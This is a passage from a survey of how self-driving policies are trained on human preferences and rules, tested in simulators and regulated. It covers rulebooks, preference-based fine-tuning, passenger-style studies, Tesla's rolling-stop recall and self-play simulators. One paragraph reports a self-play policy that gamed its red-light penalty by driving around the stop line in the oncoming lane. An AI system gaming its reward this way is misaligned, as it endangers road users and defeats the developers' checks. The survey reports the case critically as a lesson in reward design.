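The team used the answers to test a rulebook, a ranking of traffic rules by importance. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) had proposed the idea, with the safety rules at the top. To compare two drives, a program finds the most important rule that each one breaks and prefers the drive whose rule is less important. If both break the same rule, it prefers the drive with the smaller violation. A drive with a collision therefore ranks below any drive without one, and no gain in speed can make up for worse safety.

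Experts at Motional ranked 14 rules without seeing the public's answers. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other unprotected road users came first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the road. Speed limits and lane keeping were at the bottom. None of the rules rewards progress, so a car that stays parked could obey all of them.

The rulebook gave no verdict on 118 pairs, for example because one drive passed too close to a car on the left and the other too close to a car on the right. The team let a small decision tree settle these cases. They also trained models to predict the public's choice from the size of each rule violation. The table shows how often each method agreed with the majority view, which the team calculated with a Bradley–Terry model:

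| Method | All pairs | People split 60 to 40 or closer | More than 90% of people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The median participant agreed with the majority view on 84.1% of pairs, so all three methods came fairly close to a typical participant. Xu and colleagues give no comparable figure for how often Waymo's raters agree with one another.

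A model can be wrong about collisions and still have a high average, because collisions appeared in only about 14% of pairs. In one pair, the car hits a vehicle in one video and a pedestrian in the other. The rulebook ranked the collision with the vehicle as the better outcome, as did 29 of 34 people. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the collision with the pedestrian as better, although they matched the public's answers more often overall than the rulebook did.

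The rulebook has the opposite weakness. In another pair of trajectories, the car passes dangerously close to a vehicle on its right in one and strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. All 14 people preferred the slight straying, but the rulebook scored the close pass as better because it ranks driving on the correct side higher than keeping a safe distance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule when it stays below a threshold learned from data.

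In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a newer rulebook on the same answers. They grouped their rules into categories such as safety, road compliance and predictability, then ranked the categories. Their standard ranking agreed with the majority on 80.9% of pairs. Agreement rose to about 86% when they used a separate ranking for each scene, always with safety first. They apparently chose these rankings using the same answers they used to measure agreement, so the gain may be smaller in new scenes.

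One of Chang and colleagues' scenes shows why a single ranking fails. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the standard rulebook favours a lane change to keep more distance. Most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. They conclude that rules should account for who is responsible for a violation.

The scenes in Motional's data contain no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the weather is always sunny. Helou and colleagues note that viewers couldn't always tell from the videos whether the car had hit something, and that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. The answers are therefore more useful for ranking traffic rules than for finding out how much delay people would accept for extra safety.

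### TrajHF: human labels for an aggressive style

Ratings and majority votes describe what people consider good driving in general. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead aimed to teach a policy one particular style. Their method, TrajHF, uses data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto.

The team sorted takeovers into six classes by reason, such as "too aggressive" or "too conservative". They used the sorted takeovers to find situations in which driving style matters, for example when a driver could overtake in the opposite lane. Automatic rules then marked the decisive frames, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of driving labelled "aggressive".

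The policy is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a path. In fine-tuning, it generates eight paths for each scene. Paths closer to the one the aggressive human driver took get a higher reward, and GRPO makes them more likely. A second term in the loss keeps the policy close to its original behaviour. People's judgements decide which drives the policy should imitate, but the reward is based on distance from a recorded path, the measure that Xu and colleagues found unreliable.

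Five professional annotators compared the policies in 199 scenes where the original policy had clearly missed the intended style. They judged the fine-tuned policy at least as good a match for the aggressive style in 75% of comparisons, and a version that only continued ordinary training on the aggressive clips in 65%. In some scenes, the fine-tuned policy used the opposite lane to pass a cyclist or pedestrian whom the original would have followed. The team didn't report collisions or near misses for the aggressive policy, so the faster style's effect on safety is unknown.

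TrajHF also achieved a PDM score of 94.0 on NAVSIM, compared with 91.3 for the next best method in the comparison. The human labels don't appear to have contributed to this result. For this benchmark, Li, Ren and colleagues trained the basic path generator without Li Auto's general driving data, generated 100 candidate paths per scene and filtered out unsuitable ones. They don't report NAVSIM scores for the policy before and after fine-tuning on the aggressive clips.

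### DriveDPO: preferences without people

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, use preferences too, but a program creates them from the PDM score. The policy chooses among 8,192 standard paths taken from human driving. In the first stage, it learns to give each path a probability proportional to

PDM score × (similarity to the human path)^0.1

A path with a PDM score of zero gets no probability, even if it closely resembles the human drive. Among safe paths, those more like the human drive get a slight advantage.

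The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a reward model, as PRESA does. For each scene, the program samples 1,024 paths from the policy. The preferred path has the highest value in the formula above. The rejected path is the closest to the human drive among those with a PDM score below 0.3. This teaches the policy to avoid plans that look human but are dangerous, such as overtaking slightly too close to the other car.

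The table shows the NAVSIM results, with all values multiplied by 100:

| Training signal | No collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human path only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| PDM score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preferences | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

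The policy trained on the PDM score alone made the most progress but did worst on collisions and safety margins. Adding the human path made it slower and safer. Adding the preferences then raised the score by another 1.2 points, mostly through better safety, without reducing progress. The share of scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 2.7% to 1.9%. Pairing the best path with the worst raised the score by only 0.5 points and slightly reduced progress, so the choice of rejected path mattered. The human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8.

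Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the PDM score misses some risks, so preferences computed from it miss them too. The closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive is a better check. The policy had the highest success rate of the five methods compared there, but it completed only 30.6% of the routes in time and without a traffic violation.

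## Driving style chosen by the passenger, in studies and in production cars

The Gran Turismo experiments showed that developers can make a policy drive aggressively or timidly, but someone still has to decide which style each passenger gets. Several studies suggest that many people prefer a car that drives more cautiously than they do, so recording how a person drives and having the car copy it may not give them the style they want.

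### Own style, perceived style and preferred style

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), 15 university students drove a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. The 9.6-mile route included 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car and turning left at a traffic light. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through four test tasks and rated four driving styles: their own recorded driving, another student's, an aggressive style and a defensive style.

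The students didn't know that one of the styles was their own. In pilot runs, some people had recognised their driving from quirks such as badly timed braking, so the team smoothed the recordings, changed the scenery and shuffled the tasks. The team compared styles using a defensiveness score, which combined measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in a turn.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the student's own (p = 0.012). Yet 80 to 93% of students, depending on the task, preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and 46 to 67% failed to recognise their actual driving. The style students preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they perceived as their own, while their perceived and actual styles had a correlation of 0.40.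 One student said of a recording of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

This is a small study, and its main test counts each student's choices on the four tasks as separate data points, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the other two, students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own, probably because even the "defensive" car left less room than many of them did. The students could choose from only four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The simulator didn't move, so speed may have felt different than in a real car.

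### Later studies and the role of trust

Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 French speakers how fast they would drive in various written scenarios and how fast they would want a partially automated car to drive. The team told participants to assume that nobody would fine them for speeding. The table compares their average answers for clear weather with France's usual speed limits, in km/h:

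| Road | Own speed | Preferred speed for the car | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 128 | 125 | 130 |
| Secondary road | 83 | 80 | 80 |
| Town | 49 | 46 | 50 |

Participants wanted the car to drive about 3 km/h slower than they would, and the gap depended on how much they trusted automated cars. With trust rated from 1 to 5, the best-fitting line was

preferred speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

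People with the lowest trust would therefore want the car to drive about 8 km/h slower than they drive themselves, while those with the highest trust would want almost exactly their own speed. Trust explained only about 15% of the variation between people, so it is a weak guide to what any one passenger wants. People were also answering about imagined journeys and may feel differently in the car.

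In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian found a similar pattern in a survey of 352 people. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), participants averaged 0.48 for their own driving and 0.38 for the driving they expected of a self-driving car. The two scores didn't differ significantly among people who trusted the technology. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the preferences are the same.

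Other studies also suggest that passengers prefer cautious driving. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study, only some participants preferred their own driving style, and most chose a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* found that people preferred automated driving to be slower and smoother than their manual driving, with larger gaps to the car ahead.

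By contrast, Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, found that people trusted and accepted an automated car more when its driving style matched their own. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, many of the 35 participants liked their own style, but not in every situation. Delmas and colleagues also cite a study in which older people preferred a car that drove faster than they did, apparently because age had slowed their own driving.

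These results are easier to reconcile if people compare a car's driving with how they believe they drive. A car that matches the passenger's broad style, such as "aggressive" or "defensive", can raise trust even if the passenger would like a slightly larger gap than they leave when driving. This is a problem for developers who use recordings of manual driving, because how a person drives may not be how they want to be driven. Several methods therefore collect feedback while the car is driving.

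### Learning from the accelerator and brake

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental version of a Porsche driver assistance function. The production function controls only the car's speed. It uses map data to slow the car before bends and drops in the speed limit, and it keeps to the legal limit unless the driver intervenes. Drivers can press a pedal or change the set speed, but the production function doesn't save these corrections for the next trip. The experimental version stores them for that stretch of road.

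The program doesn't simply replay what the driver did, because people tend to react late and then overcorrect. It first extends the correction backwards. If a driver accelerates over a 40-metre stretch, for example, the stored correction starts up to 20 metres earlier. The program then averages the driver's speed with its own plan and smooths the result:

new speed = (planned speed + driver's speed) / 2

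Suppose the speed limit and the planned speed are both 80 km/h, and the driver accelerates to 100. Ignoring the smoothing, the car will plan 90 km/h on the next trip. If the driver accelerates to 100 again on each of the next two trips, the plan rises to 95 and then to 97.5. Averaging slows the rise above the legal limit but doesn't stop it. The program adopts changes to the set speed without averaging.

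In a simulator on a moving platform, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5 km country road with both versions. General satisfaction was 3.69 out of 5 with the ordinary version and 4.27 with the learning version, and satisfaction with the car's speeds rose from 3.06 to 4.14. Drivers' corrections were active for 55% of the driving time with the ordinary version and 23% with the learning version. Everyone tried the ordinary version first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Schwager and colleagues don't report how often the learned speeds exceeded the limit, so the results don't show how much of the gain in satisfaction came from speeding.

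Drivers mainly criticised the lack of explanation for the car's behaviour. The car could display a limit of 70 km/h but drive faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier trip. It also learned from accidental pedal presses, and drivers found the effects hard to undo. Schwager and colleagues suggest learning only from corrections that a driver makes consistently over several trips.

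### Combining steering with speech

Even a deliberate correction can be ambiguous. If a passenger steers away from a traffic cone and ends up near the edge of the lane, the steering alone doesn't show whether the passenger dislikes cones or prefers the edge. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses speech to resolve this. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, lane position and distance to cones, and each correction changes the weights.

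When the passenger steers and says, for example, "Stay away from the cones", one language model call picks out the relevant features. A second call estimates how much each weight should change and how confident it is. For each feature, the program then calculates

change in weight = (σ² · Δ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

Here Δ is how much the steering correction changed the feature, and μ is the change the language model suggested. The uncertainty σ² is small when the words are clear, and Λ is large when the feature seems irrelevant to what the passenger said.

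Suppose the steering correction gives Δ = 2 for the distance to cones, and the language model outputs μ = 1. With Λ = 1 and clear words from the passenger (σ² = 0.1), the weight changes by 1.09, close to the language model's value. With vague words (σ² = 9), it changes by 1.9, close to the value that steering alone would give. For lane position, which the passenger didn't mention, the weight changes by only 0.02 with Λ = 100, σ² = 9, Δ = 2 and μ = 0.

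Fifteen people tested QuickLAP with a steering wheel in a driving simulator. It learned the intended weights more accurately than methods that used only steering or only speech, and participants ranked it above both. They found it easier to understand than the steering-only method, but not significantly easier to use. The team had shown them which behaviour to teach, so the study tested how well people can communicate a preference, not which style they prefer.

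Processing is still slow for urgent corrections. In a pilot study with a robot arm, recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly 3 to 6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 40 to 80 metres in that time. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster models could cut the delay to less than a second.

### Asking at the right moment

A car can also ask the passenger what to do next. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) proposes a method in which the car asks only when the answer is likely to improve its next decision. The program starts with several possible sets of preferences and a probability for each. For every set, it has learned how valuable each action would be to a person with those preferences. Each answer raises the probability of the sets that fit it.

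For example, a car comes up behind a slower vehicle and can either overtake or slow down. It considers a hurried passenger and a relaxed one equally likely, and the actions have these values:

| Action | Hurried passenger | Relaxed passenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Slow down | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Without asking, either action has an expected value of 6. If the passenger always answers correctly, asking leads the car to overtake for the hurried passenger and slow down for the relaxed one, which gives an average of 9, so the question is worth 3 points. If both kinds of passenger preferred slowing down, the question would be worth nothing, however unsure the car was about who was on board. The car asks only if the question's value exceeds a threshold, which developers can raise to reduce the number of questions. The actual method also allows for wrong answers.

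Myers and colleagues tested this on 22 people with a simulated highway. Participants first stated their preferred speed and lane, then answered the car's questions. With their method, the car's average speed differed from the preferred speed by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% for a method that asked whenever it was uncertain and 11.3% for one that asked at random. Their method asked about eight questions, slightly fewer than the other two, and never asked the same question twice in a row, which the uncertainty-based method often did.

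The method assumes that the passenger answers immediately. Participants could choose speeds of up to 30 metres per second, at which a car travels 60 metres while a passenger thinks for two seconds. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting future decisions so that the car can ask earlier. Their user study measured how closely the car followed participants' preferences and how participants felt about its questions, but not whether it drove safely or obeyed the law.

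### Preferences that cannot override a rule

Passengers may ask for something illegal. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign but doesn't stop completely. The paper's method learns how a person likes the car to drive while ranking every legal drive above every illegal one.

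Engineers first write each traffic rule as a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. The rule for the stop sign is

◇□(x − x_stop ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0) ∧ □(v ≥ 0)

The symbol ◇ means "at some moment", □ means "at every moment from then on", and ∧ means "and". The condition on the position x sets where the car may stop, and v is its speed. The formula means that the car must at some point stop completely in the right place and stay there until the end of the clip, without ever reversing.

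A program then scores how well a drive satisfies its rule. Each condition has a margin, which is positive if the car meets the condition and negative if it doesn't. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins:

score = min(w₁ · m₁, w₂ · m₂)

The method learns the weights from people's comparisons but requires every weight to be positive. A positive weight can change the size of a margin but not its sign, so a drive that breaks the rule always has a negative score.

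Consider a simplified rule for a pedestrian crossing. While someone is crossing, the car must stay behind the crosswalk and below a certain speed. The first margin is the distance to the crosswalk in metres, and the second is how far the car stays below the speed limit in km/h:

| Drive | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faster, stops early | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
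| B: slower, stops late | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C: too fast, stops early | 4 | −3 | −3 | −0.6 |

A passenger who prefers A can get the first set of weights, and one who prefers B can get the second. No set of positive weights ranks C above A or B, so if a passenger says that C is best, the method can't fit that answer and fits as many of the other answers as possible.

At a stop sign, the car's speed must reach exactly zero, which leaves no margin. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace this condition with a value of plus infinity if the car has stopped and minus infinity if it hasn't, so a rolling stop scores minus infinity no matter how smooth it is.

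Eight people each compared 50 pairs of legal drives in both scenarios. On new pairs, the method predicted their choices correctly 77% of the time at the stop sign and 91% at the crosswalk. A Bradley–Terry model reached 76% and 88%, so the rules didn't reduce accuracy.

The difference in safety was much larger. Karagulle and colleagues used one participant's answers to train models on legal drives only, then had the models choose between legal and illegal ones. The Bradley–Terry model chose the legal drive in 40% of pairs, and another standard classifier in 31%. After training on 50 more pairs, each containing an illegal drive, these two models reached 87% and 100%, respectively. The rule-based method reached 100% in both tests, as its design guarantees.

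This guarantee applies to every drive, so it is stricter than a limit on the average penalty across drives. Motional's rulebook also ranks drives by the rules they break, but Karagulle and colleagues allow for personal taste among drives that break none. However, the guarantee covers only the rules engineers have written and only what the car perceives correctly. Engineers also choose the speed limit in the formula, and if they set it 10 km/h above the sign, the method will guarantee that higher limit. The team had not yet connected the learned formula to a program that controls a car.

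### Tesla's profiles and the rolling stop

Tesla had already sold cars with a setting that allowed rolling stops. Its driver assistance system, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, offered three profiles named Chill, Average and Assertive. The system let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less.

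In early 2022, after meetings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. According to the recall notice, entering such an intersection without stopping completely may increase the risk of a crash. Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there had been no safety issue because the cars continued only when the way was clear.

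Tesla described the feature in its recall filing, which settled what the cars did but not how much the rolling stops increased the risk. In the terms used for learned rewards, the feature let saved time outweigh the duty to stop when the car's software estimated that the danger was low, and the recall made that duty a constraint again.

Later versions of the system offered speed profiles. In October 2025, Tesla introduced one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next fastest profile, Hurry. Some drivers reported that their cars exceeded the speed limit in this mode. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

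In the same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports don't establish a defect, and because they concern the system as a whole, they don't show whether a faster profile makes violations more likely.

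### The school-zone petition

According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis drive too fast in school zones while the limits there are in force. It opened a review on 9 October that covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. The agency's record lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries.

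NHTSA will use the review to decide whether to grant the petition and open a full investigation. Claims Journal reported in *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) that, as of 13 October, the agency had not decided and Tesla had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The claim that the taxis speed near schools was still an allegation at that point.

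Even if the videos show speeding, they may not show why it happened. A car can exceed a limit because its developer allowed it to, or because it misread a sign or didn't recognise that the school-zone limit was in force. In September 2026, Claims Journal also reported a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. A stricter profile wouldn't correct such mistakes, because the car would be obeying the wrong limit.

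Waymo, like Tesla, is under scrutiny for how its cars behave around schoolchildren. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 into Waymo vehicles that failed to fully slow or stop for school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own several months later.

### The dispute over driving above the limit

The main safety argument for exceeding the speed limit is that a car should keep up with the traffic around it. Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters in 2014 that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 miles per hour. He said that driving more slowly could be dangerous when everyone else was speeding. This argument is most plausible on a busy motorway, where a slow car forces others to brake or change lanes. It doesn't justify speeding on an empty road or past a school, and it doesn't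 apply to rolling stops.

A second argument is that the driver should decide. Drivers have long been able to set cruise control above the limit, and Porsche's production function lets them add an offset to the legal speed. In its response to Mad Max, NHTSA also held the person behind the wheel responsible for obeying the law. That isn't an endorsement of the setting, and the agency can still investigate whether the system makes violations too likely.

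Karagulle and colleagues argue, by contrast, that an automated car should always stop completely at stop signs, whatever its passenger prefers, to protect everyone around it. The same reasoning applies to speed limits. A passenger who chooses a faster profile saves time, but pedestrians and cyclists bear part of the risk and have no say in the choice. None of the passenger studies asked people outside the car how they wanted it to drive.

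A small increase in speed can put pedestrians in much greater danger. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². From 30 km/h, it stops in about 9 metres, just in time to avoid a child standing at that distance. From 40 km/h, it hits the child at about 31 km/h.

The passenger studies also give little reason to think that most people want an automated car to speed. In the study by Delmas and colleagues, the average preferred speeds were at or below France's usual limits, even though participants were told to disregard fines. These are averages, so a minority may want to go faster, and people may become less cautious as they come to trust the technology. Still, a developer could satisfy many passengers with choices about acceleration, following distance and lane changes within the speed limit.

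The argument that the driver is responsible fails when nobody is driving. A taxi passenger doesn't supervise the car, and the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. If such a car is set to exceed the speed limit, the company has made that decision for the passenger and everyone on the street. The argument about traffic flow still applies, but the company has to defend it to regulators without pointing to a driver who could have slowed down.

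## From simulator and race track to public roads

Most of the policies described so far drove only in simulators, which approximate the physics, the sensors and the other road users, so a policy can score well by relying on something the simulator gets wrong. Tests on small race cars, in traffic simulators and on public roads show how much these errors matter. The race car and traffic simulator tests described here use hand-written rewards, and no source attributes Waymo's crash record to training on human feedback. But the same gap between simulation and road applies to policies trained on people's judgements.

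### Race cars at one-tenth scale

Many university teams test racing software on F1TENTH cars, which are a tenth the size of a real car and sense the track with a laser scanner. Evans (2023), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, found that policies trained in the usual ways for these cars chose speeds the car couldn't hold. Conventional planners raced at up to 8 metres per second, while the fastest learned policies had a maximum of 5.

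Grip limits the speed in a bend to about √(μ · g · r), where μ is the friction coefficient of the tyres, g is 9.81 m/s² and r is the radius of the bend. With μ = 1.01 and a radius of 1 metre, the limit is 3.1 m/s. A car that approaches at 6.5 m/s has to start braking at least 1.6 metres before the bend. If a simulator overestimates grip or omits brake delay, the policy learns to brake too late.

Evans used models of the vehicle in training to help policies choose speeds the car could hold. He also added a supervisor program that overrides unsafe actions. In simulation, policies trained under this supervisor never crashed and needed about a tenth as much training data, but they drove at conservative speeds. A physical car also trained without crashing, but only at constant speed, so that test did not measure how well the policy chooses its speed.

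Good results in a simulator can reverse on a real car. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) describes related work by Evans in which policies beat a conventional controller in simulation. On the physical car, the same kind of policy swerved rapidly from side to side and reached lower speeds.

The team at ETH Zurich therefore trained on the car itself. A conventional controller called MAP steers the car along a planned line, and the learned policy can raise the target speed by up to 2 m/s, lower it by up to 0.5 m/s and adjust the steering slightly. If the car crosses the track boundary or points too far away from the planned line, MAP takes over and brings it back. The policy earns points for progress and loses 10 for each takeover. The program also lowers the rewards for the ten steps before a takeover, but it sets no limit on the number of violations.

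Training took 20 to 33 minutes, or one battery charge. The team trained three policies for each combination of track and tyres and let each drive until it had completed 20 clean laps:

| Track and tyres | MAP alone, average lap | With learned policy, average lap | With learned policy, best lap | Boundary violations with learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First track, high grip | 10.50 s | 9.56 s | 9.26 s | 2 |
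| First track, low grip | 13.45 s | 12.50 s | 12.23 s | 1 |
| Second track, high grip | 8.62 s | 7.97 s | 7.57 s | 6 |

MAP alone had no violations in any of these tests. The learned policies were 7 to 9% faster on average, but they sometimes left the track, mostly by clipping a corner. A policy trained without MAP's help needed 82 minutes to reach an average of 9.97 seconds on the first track, with four violations.

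The team retrained the policy from scratch for the low-grip tyres. The result shows that the method works with different tyres, but it does not show that a trained policy can cope with a sudden change of tyres.

The team did test policies on a second track without retraining them. Unlike the tests on altered roads in Car Racing, this test included violation counts. The three policies trained on the first track had 22 violations in total on the second, and two became so unstable that the team stopped their runs. The policy with the fastest average lap, 7.78 seconds, had 14 of the violations. The average leaves out laps with violations, so a policy can look fast even if it often leaves the track. After about 20 minutes of further training on the second track, the three policies averaged 7.93 seconds per lap and had four violations in total.

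Learning on the physical car is practical here because a small car that leaves an indoor track does little damage. A road car can't safely learn to avoid pedestrians by trial and error, so developers rely on simulators for dangerous situations.

### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

Apple's GIGAFLOW is a traffic simulator built for self-play. Every simulated road user follows the same policy, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. They estimate a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, which puts the total below $8,000.

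The policy earns rewards for reaching its goal and for staying centred and aligned in its lane. It loses points for collisions, for running red lights and stop signs, and for accelerating or jerking too hard. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary randomly between road users, so some drive cautiously and others tend to run red lights. Each road user has access only to its own weights. The team used no recordings of human driving.

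They then tested a single policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the previous best result on each. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The team judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of them. In nuPlan, another benchmark built from real recordings, it collided in 15 of 1,118 scenarios. The team blamed these collisions on sensor noise, faulty starting positions, pedestrians who didn't react and other cars that ran red lights.

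Each of the 44,097 Waymax scenarios is shorter than 100 metres, so together they cover less than 4,410 km. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is more than one per 900 km. This isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving, because the recordings include many merges, turns and encounters with cyclists. Even so, it is far higher than the rate in the study's best-known result, an average of over 3 million km between incidents in GIGAFLOW itself.

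For that long test, the team reduced the random disturbances, let the policy act more often and set every road user to put safety first. The result therefore measures how well careful copies of one policy avoid each other. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Those human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so comparing the test result with these figures doesn't show that the policy is safer than a person.

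GIGAFLOW also leaves out most of perception. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, with some noise and gaps, instead of working them out from camera images. The pedestrians and cyclists are controlled by the same network as the cars and may behave unlike real people. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that all the maps are synthetic. It also criticises GIGAFLOW for giving all road users the same dynamics, but this criticism is hard to reconcile with Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of vehicles ranging from bicycles to heavy trucks.

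Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that such policies must be transferred to the physical world before anyone can make claims about them there. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains with self-play on simulated images and reports that the driving skills carry over to real-world observations after a light adaptation of the perception system. This narrows one gap between simulation and the road, but it doesn't establish how often such a car would crash in traffic.

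### Self-play on the map of a real city

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to use a self-play policy on their city's streets. They trained two policies for *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* on a map with 436 km of lanes. Both networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and were trained on far less driving. On the standard CARLA test routes, the two policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored 93.

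Some failures came from gaps in the reward. The Tartu simulator marks a red light with a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points for crossing the line. The policy sometimes drove around the end of the line in the oncoming lane and avoided the penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team examined.

The other 84% came mainly from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. The Tartu simulator, where the policy was trained, penalises a car that touches the line while the light is red. CARLA, where it was tested, also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes.

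Self-play can also produce customs that work only among copies of the same policy. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road where it had to give way. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the give-way line changed the outcome in only one test. A human driver on the side road would expect the main-road car to keep going, so both might wait and hold up the traffic behind them. It is worse if a car relies on others to give way, because it may hit someone who doesn't.

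The policy was just as inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and passed in front in 15%.

Self-driving cars could learn more familiar customs from recordings of people driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests this approach. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps cut the rate of at-fault collisions with rule-based traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Self-play on 10,000 maps reached 3.2% without human data, so a greater variety of roads helped far more in this comparison. Collision rates with rule-based traffic also don't measure whether a person would find the driving predictable.

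### What a simulator score predicts

To find out whether a simulator predicts road performance, researchers would have to test several policies in both settings and check whether those that drive better in simulation also drive better on the road. The ranking reversed in a small test of this kind with Evans's race cars. The 2026 self-play work is only indirect evidence, but it suggests caution. GIGAFLOW and the Tartu team used similar rewards, yet their policies behaved very differently at red lights.

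Scoring rules differ too. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, running a red light in CARLA loses nearly as many points as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, running a red light carries no penalty and can raise the score, because the car makes more progress.

A policy trained in one simulator can fail even in another simulator. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team randomly varied the steering and acceleration of the training cars by up to 10%, without giving the policy those values as input. This technique, called domain randomization, trains a policy to drive a range of cars instead of a single model. It helps only with the kinds of variation that engineers include in training.

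### Repairing a policy without retraining all of it

If tests reveal unsafe driving, the developer has to fix it without breaking what already works. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the original policy unchanged and add a second network that corrects it in certain situations.

Their method divides safe situations into three groups. In the first, the original policy can continue without ever crashing. In the second, it would eventually crash, but a correction can bring the car back to the first group. In the third, no correction can bring it back. One network estimates how safe the original policy is from the current state, and another estimates whether the car can recover. The correction switches on when the safety estimate falls below 0.3 and the recovery estimate is at least 0.1. It switches off when the safety estimate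 rises above 0.9.

In one recorded scene, the car approaches a red light while a vehicle enters from the side. The original policy brakes, and the two vehicles collide. The correction avoids the collision by speeding the car up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and moving it slightly to the left. A reward that simply penalises speed wouldn't account for cases like this, because slowing down isn't always safer.

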